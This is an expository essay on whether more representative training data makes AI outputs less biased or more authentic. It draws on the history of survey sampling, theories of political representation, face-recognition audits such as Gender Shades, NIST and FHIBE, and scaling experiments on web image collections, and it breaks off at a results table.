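# Representative training data, authentic AI outputs and the choice of population

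## The claim that wider data makes outputs authentic, and what its words mean

Developers train chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers to reproduce the patterns in enormous collections of text, pictures or recordings. Who wrote the text, took the pictures or spoke on the recordings therefore affects what the system produces. People call training data representative when it can stand for something larger, usually a population, and they call an output authentic when it is genuine in some respect that matters to them. Both words had several meanings long before anyone applied them to software.

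A familiar argument connects the two. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, observe that calls for representation in AI are widespread, and that many writers treat a lack of it as central to unfairness or even as its cause. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Data drawn from more of society gives a fuller, more "holistic" picture of it.
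2. A model trained on that data learns the picture.
3. A model that has learned the picture is less biased than one trained on a part of society.
4. Its outputs are therefore authentic.

Steps one and two concern resemblance between society, data and model. Step three concerns error or harm, and step four concerns genuineness. A model could closely resemble society and still make errors, cause harm or lack genuineness, so each step needs its own support.

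### The case for the claim

The argument is strongest where a system fails because its developers never gave it the relevant examples. Bergman and colleagues imagine a filter for hate speech in Portuguese, meant for use wherever people speak the language. Portuguese is an official language in ten nations, but a random sample of Portuguese text from the web would consist overwhelmingly of Brazilian posts. The word *bicha* is a slur in Brazil and an ordinary word for a queue in Portugal. A filter that had learned only the Brazilian use would presumably flag people in Lisbon for mentioning a queue, and it might miss insults used in Maputo. The obvious solution is to add text from Portugal and Mozambique. Better training on the Brazilian posts would not be enough, because nothing in those posts shows how people in Lisbon use the word.

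Real gaps of this sort can be large. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a count of the American patient groups behind clinical AI models, in which 71 per cent of the studies drew on California, Massachusetts or New York and 34 states supplied no patients. Test data with the same gaps makes them hard to detect. If developers check the Portuguese filter on the same Brazilian-heavy mixture, it will score well, and they won't find out how well it works in Angola until people there use it.

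The case also has a political side. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, distinguish two reasons for wanting all sorts of people in a process that cannot include everyone. The first is that people have a right to a voice in what affects them, and the second is that they know things about their own circumstances that outsiders do not. Either reason can apply to data when data is the main way a system's makers hear from a group.

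So steps one and two have real support, and step three has some, though how much depends on what "biased" means. An *error gap* is a difference between groups in how often a system is wrong about them, and adding examples of a neglected group is a natural remedy. An *association bias* is a learned link between a group and a trait or role, such as women and nursing. A model trained on data that faithfully records a society in which most nurses are women will learn that link.

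An episode in American insurance shows that an accurate picture can be far from fair. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on the work of the historian Dan Bouk, recount that in the 1880s life insurers charged Black applicants the same premiums as white ones for two thirds of the benefit. The companies justified this with the 1870 census and other figures, which showed higher Black mortality. Their opponents won anti-discrimination laws in a number of northern states, beginning in 1884, by arguing that mortality rates shaped by slavery might not hold in the future, and that Black applicants had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures showed. Better data might have helped settle the first argument but was irrelevant to the second.

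### How training turns data into outputs

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through two broad stages of training. The first and by far the larger is *pretraining*, which uses text gathered mostly from the web. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

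Suppose that 60 per cent of texts complete a certain sentence about breakfast with "bread", 30 per cent with "rice" and 10 per cent with "porridge". An ideally pretrained model gives the three words those probabilities. If the software draws its answers at random according to these probabilities, the answers come out in the same shares. If it always takes the most probable word, every answer is "bread". Proportional data can thus produce outputs with no variety. The shares are also shares of texts, not of people, so each person counts in proportion to how often they post about breakfast, and people who never post are not counted.

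In the next stage, *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. They also collect judgements from people or other AI models on which of several answers is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it can change the breakfast probabilities substantially. The model will move towards answering "bread" if raters like a single confident answer, or towards a list if they like a survey of world breakfasts. These raters are a second group of people, far smaller than the web's authors, and need not resemble them or any other particular group. The user's request then shifts the probabilities again.

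Image generators work differently (many learn to recover pictures from noise, guided by captions), but their outputs also depend on the original training data, later tuning and the request. Step two therefore describes an idealised pretrained model fairly well, but describes the product people use only loosely.

### Representative: the miniature and the method

Chasalow and Levy trace the word "representative" through more than a century of statistics and politics and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". Anyone who calls something representative needs to say of whom and in what way. Four ways matter for AI data: proportion (each group has the same share as in the population), coverage (there are enough examples of every relevant group), typicality, and authority to speak for others.

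The idea of representation as proportion came first in statistics. In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, told the International Statistical Institute in Berne that a carefully chosen part of a population could give useful information about the whole. Most of the audience disliked the idea. According to Brewer's *The First Controversy*, statisticians of the time believed that only a complete count was adequate, and Kiaer's idea of representation was too subjective to change their minds.

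In *The Representative Method of Statistical Surveys*, the English edition of an 1897 lecture, Kiaer (1976) describes two ways to produce an "approximate miniature" of a country. For a study of income, Kiaer's office took census forms from 128 rural districts and 23 towns. It kept only men aged 17, 22, 27 and so on at five-year intervals whose surnames began with certain letters, which left 11,427. Choosing by surname worked like a lottery, so nobody could favour an occupation or a class. For a second survey, of some 80,000 adults, officials instead chose districts to match the known mix of farming, fishing, forestry and industry. Enumerators had instructions to visit rich and poor households as well as middling ones, and the office held back some forms to add to occupations that were underrepresented.

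Kiaer then checked the income sample against the census. The share of farmers among rural men was similar in both, at 21.3 per cent in the census and 20.7 per cent in the sample, but the sample overrepresented rural factory workers by nearly a third, at 5.6 per cent compared with 4.3 per cent in the census. Kiaer thought the manner of selection mattered far more than the size of the sample.

For matters on which there was no census figure to check a sample against, Kiaer compared two barrels, one large and one small. If samples drawn from each in every direction show the same composition, one may study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Thomsen and Zhang (2023) think Kiaer had in mind a population scaled down in proportion. Chasalow and Levy call the aim behind this comparison universal representativeness, meaning a proportional match on every variable at once, and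 they use a story by Jorge Luis Borges to show that it is impossible.

In "The Congress" a group of idealists sets out to assemble a parliament of all humanity. One delegate, Alejandro Glencoe, might represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs. Nora Erfjord might represent secretaries, Norwegian women or all beautiful women. Because the categories never run out, the only perfect congress turns out to be the world itself. Even twenty yes-or-no traits define about a million kinds of person (2²⁰), and thirty-three define more kinds than there are people alive. A sample can match the population on each trait separately and still fail to match it on combinations of traits. For example, it may have the right shares of women and farmers but include no women who farm. Somebody has to decide which traits count, because the data don't determine this.

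The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman found a way round the difficulty. By 1925 the Institute had accepted sampling and left investigators free to choose between random selection and deliberate, "purposive" selection. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) examined a purposive sample chosen by two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani. They had to pick a portion of the 1921 census returns to save from destruction, and they wanted it to represent the whole country in its chief demographic, social, economic and geographic characteristics. They decided to keep 29 of the 214 districts whole. They calculated that a random draw of so few large units had only about an 8 per cent chance of landing close to the true average income, so they chose the districts by hand. Neyman remarked in a footnote that choosing such a large unit seemed to have settled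 the method of selection in advance.

Neyman asked whether the procedure for drawing a sample and calculating from it can be trusted, rather than whether the sample resembles the population. For a quantity θ, such as average income, a good procedure gives an estimate whose average over repeated samples equals θ, and an interval that contains θ in a chosen proportion of those samples, such as 99 in 100. On this view, the word "representative" properly describes the method, and the sample itself may look nothing like the population. For example, a survey might question one in every thousand members of a majority and one in every ten members of a small minority. Each majority answer then counts for a thousand people and each minority answer for ten, and the totals are right on average because the surveyors know the chances of selection.

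Random sampling does not produce Kiaer's miniature of the population either. With 1,000 respondents, an estimated share near one half falls within about three percentage points of the true share in 95 samples out of 100. Anyone who checks 200 variables in a single sample should still expect about ten of the estimates to fall outside their margins of error.

Neyman's guarantee requires known chances of selection, so it does not apply to web data used to train AI. Nobody can state the probability that a given Angolan's sentence ends up in a collection of web pages, and for many people it is zero. Collecting more data does not solve this problem. George Gallup, the American pollster, made a similar point when the magazine *Literary Digest* miscalled the 1936 presidential election. In his view, the magazine had cared about the size of its sample and not about whom it represented.

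### Likeness and authority

Politics has an older dispute about what "representation" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes four views that the theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished. *Formalistic* representation concerns the arrangements, such as elections, by which a representative gains authority and is held accountable for using it. In *descriptive* representation, a body such as a parliament represents people by resembling them. In *symbolic* representation, a figure represents a group because its members respond to that figure as theirs, as subjects may to a monarch. *Substantive* representation means acting in the interest of those represented.

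Statistical representativeness is a form of likeness, as Chasalow and Levy point out, and likeness does not imply any of the other three. Their best illustration is farm statistics. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the scheme. The department valued its reporters because they were *unlike* other farmers, being better informed and more public-spirited. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials began to ask farmers only about their own fields, and eventually they turned to random samples. Farmers no longer spoke for their towns but served as examples of farmers in general. The change was expected to improve the statistics, but it also ended the department's long relationship with its reporters.

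People whose posts enter a training dataset are treated as specimens too. Nobody chose them to speak, nobody can vote them out, and they have no say over what developers do with their words. A perfect proportional match would not change this. Data can also resemble a population only if that population has been defined, and political theorists have long struggled with the equivalent question of who belongs to "the people", known as the boundary problem.

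### Proportional match against coverage

Because a dataset has a finite size, there is a trade-off between proportion and coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured it on American census data from 2018, predicting a person's income from nine facts, including age, schooling, hours worked, sex and race. They trained simple linear models on Californians and compared samples of 31,306 people. One sample was a proportional match by age, sex and race, and those three traits alone produced 54 separate cells. For another, they sought coverage by favouring unusual people, those whose records had few close neighbours in the data. For a third, they used a procedure that tends to select records unlike one another.

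| Training data (California) | Average squared error | Gap between White and Native American predictions | Same gap, allowing for true income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 training records | 0.791 | 0.229 | 0.0016 |
| Proportional match | 0.792 | 0.240 | 0.0017 |
| Coverage, favouring unusual records | 0.832 | 0.164 | 0.0010 |
| Coverage, favouring dissimilar records | 0.799 | 0.214 | 0.0015 |

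Within California, the model trained on the proportional sample was nearly as accurate as the one trained on the full data, with a fifth of the records. Training on the sample of unusual records lowered accuracy by about 5 per cent and cut the gap between the two groups' predictions by roughly a third. Native Americans made up 0.9 per cent of the Californian records, so a proportional sample would contain only about 280 of them. Outside California, the model trained on unusual records outperformed the proportional one in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average gain of 4 per cent.

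These are small linear models of income, very different from a chatbot, and the gap columns measure how differently the model treats two groups, not how often it is wrong about each. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that such sampling helps a marginalised group only if its members' records look unusual to the procedure. The direction of the result is still what one would expect, because an average error is mostly the majority's error and a sample that copies the population will serve the majority best.

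So "wider data" in step one of the argument can mean two different projects. A developer who wants Portuguese text in proportion to the number of speakers will collect mostly Brazilian text, while one who wants the filter to work in Mozambique will collect far more Mozambican text than its share of speakers would justify. Researchers seem to lean towards the second project. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, and found the idea of coverage in 61 per cent and the idea of a miniature in 14 per cent. About 9 per cent asserted that their data was representative without giving grounds.

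### Holistic: the typical case and the spread of cases

"Holistic" has had two competing senses since sampling began. Before Kiaer, social investigators often worked by monograph. They chose one family or community as typical and described its budget, work, meals and religion as connected parts of a whole way of life. Chasalow and Levy, following the historian Alain Desrosières, explain the move to sampling by a change in what governments needed. Once local charity could no longer cope with poverty, national schemes required figures on how individuals differed, which a description of a typical family could not supply. Lie, writing on the Norwegian pioneers, likewise connects the rise of sampling with a modern "individualistic" view of society.

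The monograph shows how a household's wages, faith and cooking are connected, but not how many households live that way. The survey provides that count, but it records each household as separate variables and loses the connections between them.

A case chosen as typical can also leave out part of the population, and *Middletown* is the standard example. In this 1929 study, Robert and Helen Lynd described everyday life in Muncie, Indiana. They wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, so that they would not have to study racial and cultural change at the same time, and admitted that such a population was unusual in an American industrial city. Muncie had a growing Black population, which the Lynds left out of their results. In one table of schoolchildren's responses to a list of statements, 66 per cent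 of the boys marked as true the statement that the white race is the best on earth. According to a note beneath the table, the summary includes no answers from Black pupils.

The book became a bestseller, and newspapers and churches discussed it as a portrait of America. The historian Sarah Igo, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, calls the Lynds' representative community "less an empirical than a normative proposition". It described the country they had in mind. Igo finds something similar in the early Gallup polls, which reached too few Black Americans, immigrants, women and poor people, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a voter. So counting people does not fully protect against the Lynds' mistake, because someone still has to decide whom to count.

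Large training collections are only partly holistic in either sense. They contain much variation, but the coverage is uneven and has unknown gaps. They also contain connected accounts of particular lives, in memoirs, forums and local newspapers. But pretraining on billions of fragments does not preserve which remark came from which household, and a model asked for "a typical family" in some country may well return to the older method of presenting one portrait as the whole.

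### Authentic: four things an output might be

The philosopher Denis Dutton (2003), in *Authenticity in Art*, borrows the term "dimension word" for "authentic", meaning that nobody can tell what the word asserts until they know which aspect of the thing is in question. One of Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers, for example, is a fake Vermeer but an authentic van Meegeren. According to Windsor and García Carril Puy (2026), in *Authenticity in aesthetics*, to call something authentic is to assert that it truly has some relevant feature it is purported to have, usually one that bears on its value. Whether an AI output is authentic therefore depends in part on what someone presents it as.

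HandWiki's *Authenticity in Art* (2022) reports that Dutton mainly distinguishes nominal from expressive authenticity. Nominal authenticity concerns whether a work is correctly identified, above all by who made it. Expressive authenticity concerns whether a work truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. We need to divide expressive authenticity further here, because expressing oneself is different from giving a true account of a society. Bertinetto, who lists six kinds of authenticity in the arts, likewise separates documentary authenticity from personal and cultural authenticity.

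Four senses of "authentic" matter most for AI. If a chatbot produces a recipe for the soup that a village serves at weddings, one can ask whether the recipe comes from where its label says (origin), whether it matches what the villagers cook (fidelity), whether it expresses some cook's own memory and experience (self-expression), and whether the villagers accept it as theirs (endorsement). The answers can differ, and wider training data affects each differently.

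Data matters most for fidelity. If the model's training text contains nothing about the soup, the model is likely to offer the soup of some better-documented region, and accounts by people from the village would help. But even for fidelity, data is not enough. Post-training may make the recipe more generic, and somebody must ask the villagers whether it is right. Researchers who build survey-based measures of cultural authenticity have begun to do this for whole countries.

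"Authentic" can also mean that an output has the origin it is said to have. A recipe that a model composed originates with the model, whatever the training data, and an honest label makes it authentic in this sense. Good records of the training sources could support a narrower statement, for example that the developers trained the model on a named village cookbook. Many people judge authenticity by origin alone. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (Collins, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about AI, suggests that most people in this context equate "authentic" with "human". If the word is used that way, no dataset could make a model's output authentic.

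The sense of "authentic" that writers care about is self-expression. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, interviewed 19 professional writers and had each write two short passages with help from GPT-4. Sixteen of the 19 defined authenticity at least partly through the writer's own self, including lived experience, feeling, and a readiness to put one's name to the work. One, an Asian American romance writer, considered a story about Asian American life that a chatbot had assembled from online sources, and asked "would it have the true authenticity behind it?" The doubt does not depend on the story being inaccurate, because more online sources might improve every detail without giving the chatbot lived experience.

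The same study included a small test of whether better-matched data helps. For one of the two passages, Hwang and colleagues gave the model a sample of the writer's own work to imitate. Most of the writers preferred this version and thought it could help preserve their voice. Thirty keen readers, who did not know which passage was which, then rated how well each preserved the author's authentic voice on a five-point scale. The personalised passages averaged 3.30 and the others 3.37, a negligible difference. One writing sample in a prompt is far weaker than training, so the result does not rule out an effect from more data. Most of the writers regarded a passage as authentically theirs, even with borrowed sentences in it, if they had controlled what went into it. A model's output can therefore become a person's self-expression through what that person does with it afterwards.

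Whether the villagers endorse a recipe depends on more than its accuracy. They might reject an accurate version because nobody asked before copying it from their grandmothers' notebooks, or adopt an inaccurate one because it tastes better. Wider data can give them a reason to approve, since people seldom welcome an inaccurate account of themselves, but they may care more about how the developers obtained the data than about how much of it there is. A particular person or body also has to give the endorsement, which brings back Pitkin's formalistic question of who has the authority to speak for the village.

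## Face datasets: adding under-represented groups

Most questions about authenticity don't apply to software that analyses faces. If a system identifies two photographs as the same person, the result is right or wrong, and it doesn't express anyone's experience. Face analysis is therefore a good place to test whether broader training data reduces bias, as long as "bias" means a difference in error rates between groups. It is also the field where broader data has worked best.

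### Gender Shades and the re-audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that label a face male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). They first needed better test photographs. One standard collection of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white, and one recognition system's score of 97.35 per cent on it was not broken down by race or sex. Even IJB-A, a standard test set that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, included only about 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people.

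For their own benchmark, Buolamwini and Gebru used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Dividing the faces by gender and by lighter or darker skin gave four groups. Each made up between 21 and 30 per cent of the benchmark, which was designed to cover all four groups rather than to match the proportions of any population.

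| System (April–May 2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

These are error rates. A company that quoted only the last column could have advertised its system as right about nine times in ten. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for at least 61 per cent of each system's mistakes.

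One possible explanation was the photography, since the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were consistently good and included both lighter and darker faces. In these portraits, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women and made no other errors.

The audit measured the gap but did not establish its cause. None of the companies disclosed what data it had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data had too few examples of face shapes and gender presentations that might correlate with darker skin.

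*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides the best evidence that such gaps can shrink. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively. This contrast suggests that publicity contributed more to the improvement than general progress in the field.

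*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that the companies collected extra data on the groups their systems had been failing, often with a gain in overall accuracy. The companies may have changed other things at the same time, and they knew which test they had done badly on, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other photographs. Still, a fall in error rates of 17 points or more in about fifteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that darker faces are simply difficult for software.

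### Error gaps in 2025 and 2026

Labelling faces as male or female is a different task from recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Border agencies and police mostly want recognition, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests algorithms for it. An algorithm produces a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive when it matches photographs of two different people.

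NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces false negatives and false positives to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting of dark skin produces them, as does a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short traveller, so the obvious remedy is better photography. False positives occur even with excellent portraits, when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. NIST names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause, so adding under-represented groups should help reduce false positives.

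NIST's tables, which it updated in March 2025, compare false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. NIST sets each algorithm so that it wrongly matches about 3 in every 100,000 pairs of strangers overall. Suppose an agency compares one photograph with a database of a million other people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. At the overall rate, about 30 strangers would match. If the rate for that group were ten times higher, about 300 would.

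Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these gaps remained in NIST's September 2026 results for one-to-one matching, even as the ranking of the best algorithms changed. But both average errors and demographic disparities are falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms that companies have submitted to NIST, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

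### The best mix for a fixed number of images

If adding images of a neglected group helps, the practical question is how many to add. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error with a formula:

error ≈ σ² × *m*^(−p) + τ² × *n*^(−q) + δ

Here *m* is the number of training images from the group and *n* is the total number of training images. The first term shrinks as *m* grows, the second shrinks as *n* grows, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly the two terms shrink.

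In a simplified example, a developer can collect 10,000 images for a population in which one group makes up 90 per cent and another 10 per cent. Each group's error is 5 divided by the square root of its number of images, so *p* is one half, σ² is 5, and the other terms are zero.

| Images from the smaller group | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
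| 1,000 (proportional match) | 5.3% | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| 1,900 (lowest average) | 5.6% | 11.5% | 6.15% |
| 5,000 (equal numbers) | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Matching the population's proportions does not give the best mix, even for a developer who cares only about average error, because each extra image of a group helps less than the one before. With 9,000 images of one group and 1,000 of the other, an extra image of the smaller group lowers that group's error 27 times as much as an extra image of the larger group lowers the larger group's. The smaller group has only a ninth as many people, so its extra image lowers the average error three times as much (27 ÷ 9 = 3). Shifting images toward the smaller group keeps lowering the average error until an extra image of either group would lower it by the same amount.

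Rolf and colleagues show that this happens when each group's share of the images is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. In the example, raising 0.9 and 0.1 to the power of two thirds gives 0.932 and 0.215. The smaller group's share of the images is therefore 0.215 out of 1.147, or roughly 19 per cent.

Moving from 10 to 19 per cent barely improves the average, but it changes who bears the errors. The larger group's error rate rises by 0.3 of a percentage point, while the smaller group's falls by 4.3. Going on to equal numbers closes the gap entirely but makes the average worse. Whether that is worth it depends on how much one cares about equality between groups, which the formula cannot determine. Favouring unusual records also reduced average accuracy somewhat in the census experiment by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, so it is easy to go too far.

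The example makes the strong assumptions that images of one group do not improve the model's accuracy on the other, that both groups are equally hard to learn and have the same exponent, and that every image costs the same and is correctly labelled. Adding shared learning between groups (the τ term) and a fixed floor (δ) would change the errors but leave the smaller group's best share at 19 per cent, because the total number of images is fixed. If the smaller group were harder to learn, with a larger σ, it would need more than 19 per cent. A smaller exponent would bring its best share closer to proportional representation. With *p* at 0.2, that share is about 14 per cent.

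Rolf and colleagues compared the formula with five real datasets, none of them of faces. The estimated exponents were close to one half for pictures of animals and vehicles, at 0.47 and 0.54, but only 0.13 and 0.20 for photographs of skin lesions. The estimates were also unstable. In one experiment on book reviews, the researchers used a small pilot sample to choose the mix for a larger dataset that would minimise error for the worse-served group. Over ten trials, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. The formula is therefore more useful as an argument against automatically matching each group's share of the population than as a way to choose a mix. In both image tasks, however, average error changed little over a wide range of mixes and rose sharply once a group was nearly absent.

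A developer who can't collect more images can give the existing images from a small group more weight during training. Rolf and colleagues found that this sometimes helped, particularly when the group was very scarce, but it helped less than starting with a good mix of groups. On the book reviews, one common weighting method made the results worse.

Some groups hardly need their own examples in the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on datasets of fixed size, varying a chosen group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. However, a model for skin lesions was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on images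 from that source.

Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between a model's internal representations of different groups helped predict how much a group would gain. It was a better guide than the group's scarcity in the original data or the model's initial performance on it, neither of which reliably predicted the gain. If the model already represents two groups in much the same way, what it learns from one carries over to the other. They did not test faces, but the result is a reason not to assume that every error gap comes from a shortage of examples.

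### Consent and the choice of categories

Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, describes IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, a varied selection of photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. IBM labelled the facial features so that researchers could use the dataset to check their systems for bias. The photographs carried permissive copyright licences, but the people in them had not agreed to this use. IBM soon faced a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric information (data about the body that can identify someone), and so did Microsoft and Google, which had used the dataset. IBM withdrew the collection at once and not long afterwards announced that it was retreating from face recognition in general.

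Xiang, who leads AI ethics at Sony, points out that other collections of Flickr photographs had been available for years without a lawsuit. The one that ended up in court was meant for checking fairness. The financial risk was serious, since Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under the same law. A company might reasonably conclude that not checking for bias was safer.

Dataset builders also have to decide which groups to count. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because people who share a racial label vary widely in appearance, and the labels change between countries and over time. Their scale is also skewed, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others would see as white. For recognition tests, NIST (2019) often had only a person's country of birth, which it used as a rough proxy for race, limiting the analysis to 24 countries with relatively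 little long-distance immigration. That may work for Poland or Kenya, but it leaves out countries like Brazil, where ancestry is very mixed. National censuses don't provide a common standard, because they divide people differently and some governments refuse to record race at all.

### Sony's consent-based benchmark

Sony's researchers have tried to show that a diverse face dataset can also respect the people in it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. It is for testing systems, not training them. Participants sent in their own photographs and described their own ancestry and pronouns. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, which for the median participant was twelve times the local minimum wage. Africa supplied 44.7 per cent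 of the images and Europe 4.4 per cent, so the dataset again covers many groups but is far from proportional to the world's population.

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or matching two faces. The models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. Some models departed a long way from this pattern. One face detector did worst on light-skinned people of African ancestry who use "he", while another did best on those who use "she". The gaps were much larger when the researchers combined skin tone with ancestry than when they used either alone, which suggests that skin type alone, the measure in *Gender Shades*, misses some of the disparity.

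Detailed labels made it possible to look for causes. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting any more women's faces. Older people fared worse with software that divides a face into its parts, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair badly. The labels also helped with a contradiction between test sets. Models that detect people in a scene did better on darker skin in FHIBE and better on lighter skin in an older benchmark. For one of these models, the skin-tone difference in FHIBE disappeared in pictures where most of the body was visible. (FHIBE revealed association biases in models trained on web images as well.)

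The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 per image, it would cost about $150 million to match the 14 million images in ImageNet, the web collection that did much to start the boom in deep learning. Collecting images with consent in this way is affordable for a test set, but hardly for training data on the scale that developers are used to.

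The collection has gaps of its own. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, which must have excluded many people in those 81 places. Combining age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer. Higher pay for people who were hard to find also gave others a reason to send in photographs of somebody else. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched online for a random 400 of the remaining participants, found 14 and removed them too. The photographs are also less varied than those on the web, and on many tasks the models scored better on FHIBE than on web-based tests. The errors FHIBE reveals may therefore be smaller than those people meet in practice.

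### Better coverage as better surveillance

Consent to appear in a dataset does not cover what others later do with a more accurate system. Buolamwini and Gebru noted in 2018 that American police could already search face databases covering at least 117 million people. They cited an investigation which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be subjected to these searches. A group can be under-represented in the data that developers use and still be disproportionately subjected to the finished system.

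Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) use a recent case to make the objection in their opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*. During a federal immigration campaign in Minnesota in 2026, agents used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they encountered and search for them in several government databases. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. Gurmu and colleagues argue that such tools widen immigration enforcement into a dragnet that reaches both migrants and citizens.

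Better training data would reduce both false positives and false negatives. Fewer false positives would mean fewer people mistaken for someone else, a benefit that matters most to groups with high error rates now. Fewer false negatives would make the app better at finding the people it is meant to find, which opponents of the campaign will count as a harm. This disagreement could remain even if the error gap between groups closed completely.

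Staying out of the data gives people little protection. Sony AI's *What If Fairness Started at the Dataset Level?* (2025) describes a dilemma between being "unseen" and being "mis-seen", because a group missing from the data is more likely to be misidentified. A person who has kept every photograph off the web can still be scanned by an agent with a phone. Rules about use protect people better, and several American jurisdictions have placed moratoriums on police use of face recognition.

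## Web image collections: from 400 million to 100 billion pictures

Sony's researchers paid $10.75 for each picture they collected with consent. Web pictures cost a tiny fraction of that, so developers who want more variety have mostly gathered more of them, arguing that a big enough collection will include even uncommon things. Whether a bigger collection makes a model less biased depends on what changes as the collection grows.

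These collections pair pictures with text published alongside them, such as a page title or the alt-text that describes a picture to people who cannot see it. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP has one part that turns pictures into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts until a picture's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts. To decide whether a photograph shows a stove, the model compares it with "a photo of a stove" and similar phrases for other objects, then picks the closest. Developers reuse parts of these models in image generators and chatbots that accept pictures.

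### One, ten and a hundred billion pairs

The largest published experiment on this question comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered WebLI-100B, a collection of 100 billion picture–text pairs, ten times as many as the largest such dataset reported before. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs and trained models of three sizes on each.

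Every model trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats. A model with the smallest dataset saw each picture 100 times, while a model with the full dataset saw each picture once. All the models therefore used the same amount of computing power, and any difference in results reflects the value of new pictures over repeated ones.

Because the subsets were random, they all had nearly the same mix. Telugu, a language of southern India, accounts for 0.036 per cent of the web pages behind the collection, which implies roughly 360,000 Telugu pairs in the smallest dataset, 3.6 million in the next and 36 million in the largest. More data of this kind improves coverage but does not correct any mismatch between the data's proportions and a population's.

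| Largest model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Choosing the right caption (COCO) | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
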